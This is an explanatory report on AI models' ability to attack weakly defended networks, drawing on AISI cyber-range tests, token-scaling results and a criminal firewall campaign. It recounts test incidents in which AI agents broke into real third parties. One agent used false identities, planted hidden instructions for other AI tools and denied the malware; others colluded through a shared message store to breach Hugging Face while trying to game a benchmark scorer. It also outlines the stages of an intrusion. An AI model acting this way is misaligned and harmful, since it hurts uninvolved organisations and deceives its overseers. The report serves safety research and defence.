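# How far AI models can find and attack weakly defended computer systems, and which defences are proportionate

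## What counts as a weakly defended system and how an attack on one unfolds

An attack on a computer network usually takes many steps, and most of them used to need a skilled person. AI models can now do much of that work. Frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time, can act as agents, using software tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked how well such models can hack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, concluded that Anthropic's model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided that the attacker already had access to the network.

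In AISI's wording, "at least" marks a lower bound. The model took over a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests, in some of its attempts, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget per attempt. "Autonomously" describes how the model worked after it started. It does not cover the decision to attack or the choice of victim, because AISI's staff had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. "Enterprise systems" are ordinary office IT, such as file servers and staff accounts, not the equipment that runs a factory or a power station. AISI put no number on "small", which most naturally means a network with few machines rather than a company with few staff.

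A weakly defended network is one where nobody would notice an intruder. This differs from a vulnerable network, which has a flaw that an intruder could use to get in. AISI's ranges had no defensive tools and no active defenders, meaning people or software that detect an intruder and respond during the attack. The model was also not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, so AISI could not say in April whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

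For a real organisation, the condition about access probably matters most. An intruder first needs a foothold, a point of access inside the network. AISI provided one in its test, but a real attacker has to find one, and how hard that is depends a good deal on how the victim has set up its equipment. The test also measured only capability on a simulated network, so it does not show whether models choose their own victims or how often criminals run such attacks.

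### The weaknesses that matter most

A weakly defended system is a computer or network with known, fixable weaknesses and nobody watching for intruders. The weaknesses are usually mundane. An invented example is a firm of 20 people that designs and fits kitchens. A server in the back office holds its drawings, orders and accounts. A firewall, which controls traffic between the office and the internet, also lets staff log in from home. A contractor installed both four years ago, and the office manager has looked after them since.

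The contractor left the firewall's administration page, which controls its settings, open to the whole internet in order to fix problems remotely. Anyone who finds the address can reach the login form. The contractor also used the same password for the firewall and the server's administrator account. Neither login requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so that password alone is enough to log in to either one.

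The server is also two years behind on updates. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that the software had a flaw, and any machine without the update becomes an easier target. Delays in updating are normal. The security vendor Tenable reports in *Vulnerability Watch* that the median time to apply a fix was 43 days in the 2026 edition of an annual data breach study by the American telecoms company Verizon, up from 32 a year earlier.

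The last two weaknesses determine how bad an intrusion becomes. The kitchen firm keeps no logs (records of who logged in, when, and what they did), so an intruder could be inside for weeks, and afterwards nobody could establish what had gone missing. The firm copies its files every night, but to a drive attached to the same server, so whoever controls the server can delete the copies.

### The stages of an intrusion

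None of the stages is new. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The stages are easier to follow in a real campaign from early 2026, because the criminals left their plans and their victims' details on a publicly accessible server, where investigators at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found them. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group with modest skills and extensive help from commercial AI services broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in under six weeks.

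An attack starts with finding exposed machines. Software scans the internet for login pages of a certain type, and the kitchen firm's firewall turns up in the results with many others, so the attacker doesn't need to have heard of the firm. AWS judged the targeting in the case it reported to be opportunistic and not aimed at any particular industry.

The attacker then has to get in. The criminals in the AWS case tried commonly reused passwords on login pages that didn't require a second factor, and AWS did not see them exploit any flaws in the firewalls' own software. Elsewhere, missing updates are the more common way in. Security Point Break (2026) cites Verizon's study of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year before, while abuse of login details fell to 13%. Part of that fall comes from a change in how Verizon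 sorts its cases, so the order of the two figures is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. The kitchen firm is vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

The intruder now has a foothold but may have only an ordinary user's rights. The next aim is to gain higher privileges by taking control of an administrator account, which can read every file, create new users and switch off protections. This often doesn't require real expertise. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended security settings, cites Verizon's finding that 83% of incidents at this stage involved no software flaw. Intruders instead used bad settings, overly generous permissions and stolen passwords. In at least one of the networks in the AWS case, the chief administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the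 firewall. The kitchen firm has made the same mistake, so its intruder gets through this stage in about a minute.

Spreading means using those rights to reach other machines. At the kitchen firm, an intruder on the server only has to reach the office manager's laptop and the backup drive. In larger networks, spreading can take dozens of steps, and intruders alternate between gaining privileges and spreading until they control what they came for. The criminals in the AWS case copied complete databases of login details from several organisations and then targeted the backup servers.

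The last step is to make money. The intruder can copy the kitchen firm's customer records and threaten to publish them, or use ransomware to scramble the files and demand payment for restoring them. Many intruders do both. Intruders are interested in backups because a firm that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. AWS believed the criminals it observed were preparing to use ransomware, but it did not report any ransom demand.

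AISI's April finding applies mainly to the later stages of an attack, because the model started with network access and had to gain control of the whole network from there. The test largely did not cover finding the kitchen firm on the internet or getting past its firewall, though the AWS case suggests that a badly configured firewall may do little to stop anyone.

### Small firms and weak ones

The best British evidence on how many organisations resemble the kitchen firm is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, the interior ministry. It draws on interviews with a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Among other things, the survey measures whether a firm has technical controls in all five areas covered by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed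 certificate. The five areas are firewalls, secure settings, control of user access, protection against malicious software, and updates.

| Share of UK businesses | All | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second login factor for at least some systems | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Have a policy of applying security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Use security monitoring tools or monitor user activity | 48% | 80% | 91% |
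| Keep backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Have controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Reported a breach or attack in the past 12 months | 43% | 65% | 69% |

Most British businesses have fewer than ten staff, so the first column mostly reflects very small firms. Backups are nearly universal, but the figure covers backups of any kind, including a drive like the kitchen firm's. The five areas leave out both backups and logging, so a firm can satisfy all five without anyone monitoring its systems.

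Firms of the kitchen firm's size, with 10 to 49 staff, do somewhat better than the smallest. DSIT and the Home Office found that 12% of them held the Cyber Essentials certificate, up from 5% a year earlier, and that 64% paid an outside company for cyber security. Other measures became less common, including cyber risk assessments, which 41% had carried out in the past year, down from 48%. Very few had an IT specialist in charge of security, and the person responsible was most often a general office manager.

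Of these small firms, 46% reported a breach or attack in the past year, and 24% had been victims of a cyber crime. Most of these incidents were phishing, fraudulent messages that try to trick staff, so neither figure measures how common intrusions of the kind AISI simulated are. About half of all businesses that reported any breach or attack had experienced only phishing. Only 1% of businesses reported ransomware, down from 3% the year before. The survey also covers only attacks that firms noticed and were willing to mention. Firms without logs will notice fewer, which may partly explain why large companies report more. All the interviews took place before AISI published its April finding, so the survey is a baseline and cannot show what models of that class have changed.

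Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* reports that small and medium-sized businesses made up 96% of known ransomware victims in the Verizon study. That is compatible with the British 1%. Nearly all businesses are small or medium-sized, so they would make up most of the victims even if attackers chose targets at random. The 96% therefore doesn't measure a firm's chance of becoming a victim.

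Small businesses can be well defended, although the table could be read as suggesting otherwise. Roughly a quarter of all businesses had controls in all five areas, and most of those must be small because there are so few medium and large companies. A 20-person firm with cloud services, automatic updates, a second login factor and a competent outside provider has few weaknesses for an intruder to exploit. It also has fewer machines that could be overlooked than a larger firm does.

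Large organisations can have weakly defended systems too, because they forget about machines or cannot afford to replace them. A hospital with thousands of well-kept computers and one neglected server is weakly defended at that server. Three in ten large businesses in the survey lacked controls in at least one of the five areas. One big manufacturer told the interviewers that its machinery depended on old software that could never meet the standard. In the AWS case, some clusters of compromised firewalls appeared to belong to large organisations or to companies that run IT for others. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that even hackers with links to foreign states often get in through flaws for which a fix already exists. The centre's head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including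 keeping systems running after their makers had stopped supporting them. According to Martin, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

### How much of the attack the AI does

People use "AI attack" for at least three different things, and the kitchen firm could suffer any of them.

In the mildest version, the AI advises and a person does the work. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a scale from level 0 (no tools) to level 5 (full autonomy), on which an AI that helps with planning while humans execute is at level 2. Much of the AWS case looks like this. At one point the criminals gave an AI service the complete internal layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to reach the machines they could not get into. They got plans and a large collection of custom tools, but were often stuck when conditions differed from the plan.

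In the next version, a person chooses the target and the AI carries out the stages. For example, someone gives an agent the kitchen firm's address and a working password and tells it to take over the server. AISI's April test worked this way, as do most of the attack systems that researchers build. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 47 attack systems and placed 39 at its highest level of autonomy, mostly with no human approving the steps. These are research projects, so the count doesn't show what criminals use.

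An AI that carries out an attack itself can achieve much more than a person taking advice from one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had earlier given people a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises solved by finding a hidden piece of text. Help from the chatbots available in August 2025 made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks, even with eight hours available. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same tasks to an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. It solved each in under an hour, on simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The agent also ran on newer models than the chatbots, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of letting the AI act, though which change helped more hardly matters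 to a would-be attacker.

In the third version, an AI agent working on something else breaks into the kitchen firm, without being assigned to, because the firm has something the agent can use. Scales of autonomy do not really capture this. Even level 5 in *Cybersecurity AI* describes an AI that needs no help with its tasks, but does not specify who set them.

The clearest example comes from a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models in July 2026. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that agents directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project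 and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents went outside the test even with correct instructions. AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agents were trying to solve the challenge AISI's staff had given them, rather than pursuing a purpose of their own, but in doing so they targeted people nobody had named.

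## Who chooses the target: the operator, the software or the model

The agents in AISI's July tests attacked people nobody had named as targets, which is unusual. In most attacks, a person chooses the victim, or at least the kind of victim. This matters to small firms because each way of choosing targets puts different firms at risk, and only one is designed to select for weak security.

### Three kinds of target selection

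In the simplest case, a person names the victim. A dismissed employee might give an agent the kitchen firm's address and tell it to wipe the server. The agent's skill affects how the attack goes, but the employee chose the target before the agent started. The best proof of this is the instruction itself, in a prompt, message or plan that predates the first contact with the firm's network. Failing that, investigators can look for preparation that makes sense for only one victim, such as fake emails that mention its staff and current orders. AISI set the target in its April test, so the results provide no evidence of how models choose targets.

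A person can also set a criterion, such as a missing update or a certain make of firewall with its login page open to the internet, and have software scan for matches and rank them. None of this needs AI, although a language model could refine the ranking, for example by estimating which firms could afford a ransom. The attacker may never have heard of the kitchen firm but did decide to attack whatever the scan turned up. The evidence for this kind of targeting is the list of candidates and the rule that sorted it. If those are unavailable, another clue is that the victims share a technical feature and not much else. The AWS case appears to fit this pattern, because the victims shared one make of firewall and the attacker moved on to softer targets when a network proved difficult.

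In the third kind, a model pursuing a goal picks a system that nobody assigned. This is harder to prove, because the traces of a break-in show what an agent did but not what its operator told it to do. Investigators need the complete instructions to check that nobody named the system or set a criterion that covered it. They also need a record of the agent's steps to find where the system first appeared. Ideally, they would rerun the model from just before that point with one detail changed to see whether it makes the same choice.

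It also matters whether the agent believed the system was part of its assignment. Attacking the wrong company by mistake and knowingly attacking an outsider both count as the model's choice, but clearer instructions might prevent the mistake while doing little to stop the deliberate attack.

Usually only a developer or tester has records complete enough to show that the model chose the target. If a criminal's agent attacked a second victim on its own, it would look to outsiders as if the criminal had chosen that victim. The known cases of models choosing targets therefore come from developers and testers investigating their own agents, and there may be others.

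### How AISI's agents came to attack a real project

The main evidence for the third kind is the July incident at AISI, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Sol took two of the actions, both in the same run. Mythos 5 took the rest in the other nine runs, about one in five of its total. That fraction is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

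In a blog post with extracts from AISI's technical report, Willison (2026) describes how that agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for keywords related to the exercise's setting. The agent found a public project that it appeared to mistake for part of the task, and it decided to get malicious code into that project. Nothing in this account suggests that it was looking for a badly protected project.

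The effort lasted more than a day. The agent invented reviewers to vouch for its code, emailed both of the project's maintainers under false names, and planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to support the denial.

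The maintainer refused the code during an ordinary review of changes to shared software. A project whose maintainer approved changes without reading them would probably have let it in. According to AISI, the difference between failure and success in several cases was small and depended on people being alert, and there was no technical barrier in those cases that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

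AISI had created much of the opportunity itself by giving the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools, and switching off the developers' misuse filters, to measure what the models could do at their best. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough. According to *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from the law firm news service Out-Law, the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, and AISI had not told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. The faulty prompts may also have contributed, but they cannot explain the runs with correct instructions.

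The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew that its targets were real. After the public challenge, for instance, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests that it was trying to fool somebody, but it might have done the same if it thought the people were simulated.

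### Wrong names and neighbouring addresses

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, including Mythos 5, found similar cases when it reviewed old tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the search doesn't measure how often agents break into strangers' systems when they can reach them.

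In all four incidents, the model was given a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target and told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The instructions did not limit where the model could look. The models then found their victims in different ways.

Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real company because of its name, not its weak security. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model failed to break into its practice target after about 1,800 actions. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company in its test and found a real company with a nearly identical name. About 25 actions later it was downloading the email addresses of the company's users, and it went on to delete an account and read people's chat histories. Three other runs of the same test also reached the company. Weak security probably explains why the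 model got into the real company so quickly after failing against the practice target. Anthropic says the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex flaws.

An internal research model chose a target by its network address. Its practice machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model set out to find it again. It scanned about 9,000 targets, concluded that the machines at addresses near its old target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's system with well-known methods. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Changing the instructions to let the model end a task it could no longer complete made more difference. It then ended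 the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. It tried eight times, but the command for giving up did not work. It then got into a machine belonging to an outside organisation, where it found a password in a file that gave it full control. In its stated reasoning, the model treated nearly everything it attacked as part of the exercise. It targeted this machine because it could reach it, and poor handling of passwords made the intrusion much worse.

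Mythos 5 did not pick its victim. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages in isolation. The model went further into only one of them, a company that had mistakenly leaked its login details to the model, and used those details to enter its live database. The model had no prior information that this company existed.

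### Whether the models knew

In July Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, because the models had reasoned that everything they met was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from its run, one piece at a time and without the context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly written that the system was real in about 1% of its actions.

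The researchers then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. However, the model went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

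This bears on AISI's open question because the same model was involved in most of AISI's incident. Even if AISI could establish that the agent suspected its targets were real, that suspicion alone might not have stopped it. Instructions about limits were more effective, but their effect faded. A reminder that only the assigned systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next step, and in 40% when given three turns earlier.

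All four Claude models in these incidents were working on hacking exercises, but models can also try to overstep limits in other work. Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

### Why OpenAI's agents went after Hugging Face

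In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the break-in for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

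The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the specified way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Around 1,200 agents eventually used the store for messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

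Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. On 9 July one agent found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted collection of another model's attempts at a very similar benchmark, and posted a request for login details on the board. The next day another agent found two working sets exposed on the internet.

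Those logins gave the agents only some of the access they were seeking. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the logins discovered a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. The flaw let it read files on a server, including more login details. By that afternoon another agent could run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents began to spread from machine to machine. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

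Wijk and colleagues examined the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven gave reasons connected with the scorer, such as finding its source code, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 44 were partly just exploring (an agent could have several reasons). The exact counts are uncertain because AI agents sorted the reasons and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely. The overall pattern fits the messages on the board, where agents often expressed only a vague hope of finding something useful.

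Mistaken identity explains much less here than in the Claude incidents. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Such hesitation rarely changed what the others did. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

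Hugging Face was monitoring its systems, so in that respect it was not weakly defended. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login details for its services, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with public models. Willison (2026) called the attack "very sophisticated". The agents had first needed a previously unknown flaw to get out of OpenAI's test environment. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

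Weak security brought most of the agents into the attack, but only after Hugging Face had become a target. The company became a target on 9 July because of the data it held, a day before anyone on the board had a working login and two days before the server flaw was discovered. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one of them confirmed that the flaw worked, after which the share rose above 90%.

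### Whether weak security attracts agents

By September there were more such cases. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, including reused login details that someone had left exposed. This does not necessarily mean that agents seek out weak systems.

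An agent may break into only weakly defended companies without having chosen them for their weakness. Suppose it needs something that ten companies hold, and three of the ten have left a password exposed. It tries the companies in random order until it gets into one. If it cannot break into the other seven, it will always end up inside one of the three, and every recorded break-in will have used basic means. On average it will have failed at just under two companies first, but those failures may go unnoticed, and reports of break-ins mostly list successful attempts.

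To tell whether an agent prefers weakly defended systems or only succeeds against them, investigators need to know which systems it tried without success and which it passed over. The recorded cases mostly suggest that agents choose targets for their usefulness. Opus 4.7 kept at its assigned target for 1,800 actions before it looked elsewhere. AISI's agent chose a project whose maintainer read the code, and kept trying for hours after someone had exposed it. OpenAI's agents chose a platform with a capable security team because they thought the platform had what they needed.

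The research model that scanned 9,000 targets comes closest to choosing by weakness, but it selected targets for their closeness to a lost machine, on the theory that the flag might be nearby. Ease of entry mattered only once it started trying to break in. It worked much as the criminals in the AWS case did, except that the model set the criterion itself.

If agents try enough systems, weak ones will make up most of the victims, whatever the agents are looking for. For the kitchen firm, that can be almost as bad as agents preferring weak targets. The firm's protection in that case is that it has little an agent would want. But it does have a machine on the internet and some stored passwords, and in Anthropic's fourth incident, a machine the model could get into was enough.

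None of this shows how common such attacks are outside laboratories. Nearly all the agents were told to hack something and ran without the filters that public products have. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace of software fixes.

Newer models also appear to stray less. Anthropic built a simulated version of its incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give. OpenAI's *Safety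 overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope, and that it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both comparisons measure whether a model oversteps its limits, not which systems it would pick when it does.

### An experiment that would measure selection

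No published study seems to have tested directly whether agents prefer weak targets. The closest is a set of replays in which Anthropic changed what Opus 4.7 saw at the real company and counted how often the model still acted against it. In some cases the model only read pages or user data, while in others it altered something, tried to get around a login or scanned for flaws.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Went further | Took no action |
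|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| A notice on the system prohibiting access | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| An instruction to the model that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was. It had assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise, and the important question was whether it had permission. A plain notice cut the more intrusive actions to about a tenth of their former rate, at least for this model in this situation. A criminal's agent, or one of the OpenAI agents that knew they had no permission, might well ignore the same notice.

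The same method could test whether weak protection affects which machine an agent attacks. Researchers would build a sealed network in which several machines were equally useful for the agent's task, give a random half of them weak protection, and shuffle their names, addresses and order. They would make the assigned target unreachable, because several of the real incidents began that way, and include a working way to give up in the instructions. The main measurement would be which machine the agent attacked first. Failed attempts would count as much as successful ones, which avoids the filter.

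An agent with no preference would start with a weak machine half the time. If agents actually did so 65% of the time, about 85 separate runs would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. AISI did 122 runs in July, so the cost should not be an obstacle. The runs would have to be properly isolated, because agents at both AISI and OpenAI found ways to leave messages for one another.

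Two variations would make the result more useful. In the first, the machines would look identical from outside, so the agent could learn how well protected each was only by trying to break in. The researchers would measure how long it kept attacking a well-protected machine before it turned to another. In the second, the well-protected machine would hold exactly what the agent needed, and the weak one only something that might help. Varying how useful the weak machine's contents were would show how much usefulness an agent will give up for an easier break-in.

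The hardest part would be making the network convincing. In every run of Anthropic's simulation in which a model did severe harm, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. An agent that realises it is in an experiment might attack whichever machine it thinks the designers intended, and a weak machine would look like the intended target. The researchers could partly check for this by telling some agents that the network was simulated and comparing their choices with the other agents'.

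## What tests on undefended networks show

In most published tests, the testers choose which network the agent attacks and measure how far it gets. The best-known results come from two cyber ranges that AISI built, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

### How a cyber range test works

The Last Ones is a simulated company office network with a deliberately built route to full control. AISI gives the agent a foothold inside and tells it to take over the whole network. The route has 32 steps, starting with a survey of the other machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

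AISI counts how many attempts reach full control and how many steps each attempt completes. The step count separates an agent that fails near the end from one that barely gets started, but it is a rough measure of skill because steps differ in difficulty and one hard step can stop many attempts at the same point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent learns only whether it has finished, not how many steps it has completed. It therefore has to judge its own progress.

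AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the limit covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An agent typically rereads much of its own record before each action, so the limit allows fewer actions than its size suggests.

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI usually runs ten attempts at the full budget. Ten is still too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

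Attackers may care less about the success rate than about whether any attempt works. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. On a network that nobody is monitoring, the attacker loses little from failed attempts except the money spent on tokens.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. AISI's April test weakened that conclusion. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps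 and never finished.

The figures changed within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, their nine successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's result probably matters more, because it showed that a second company's model could do the same thing.

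Better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved comes from Cooling Tower, a simulation that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so the result was little evidence of its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the newer checkpoint became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's April conclusion had covered only enterprise systems, and the May result extends it to at least one simulated industrial network, also undefended.

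Simple attacks on undefended networks no longer challenge the best models. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, runs a set of short network attack simulations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every attempt at these, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer operations, which require a model to plan and recover from failures, were harder. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on these, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. AISI has moved on to harder test networks, including the better-protected one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

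### Why more tokens bring more progress

Much of hacking is trial and error. When an agent tries a password or tests a suspected flaw, the machine's response usually shows whether it worked, and a failure can suggest what to try next. With more tokens, the agent can test more ideas and recover from more mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that larger token budgets help most where agents can check their own work in this way. Larger budgets made almost no difference on a benchmark of medical questions.

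Until late 2025, larger computing budgets seldom helped much in hacking tests, because models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. AISI's agents also had a tool that let them keep track of more of their history during long runs.

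In that study, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(T) ≈ a + b × log₂(T)

Here S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens per attempt, and b is the gain from one doubling of T. The constant a sets the starting level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds around 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last takes 25 million. The formula holds only over a limited range, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

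Average success rates don't show that some tasks seem impossible until the token budget is large enough. AISI's agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The number of tokens needed also grows with the time a person would need for the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens.

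A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped its April test at 10 million, as it did with some older models, Mythos Preview would have finished none of its ten attempts, and readers might have concluded that it could not take over a network.

More tokens don't help every model equally. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, short of the maximum, whereas the version AISI tested in April was still improving at the limit. For the newer checkpoint, starting again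 might work better than continuing a long attempt that has gone wrong, but the data are not enough to tell.

### What AISI's time horizons measure

AISI also runs a large collection of capture-the-flag tasks, each testing a particular skill. In April, Mythos Preview solved the expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

A time horizon expresses results like these as a length of time. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's success rates on shorter and longer tasks, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would complete about four in five tasks that take an expert that long, provided they resemble AISI's tasks. The model itself might take more or less time.

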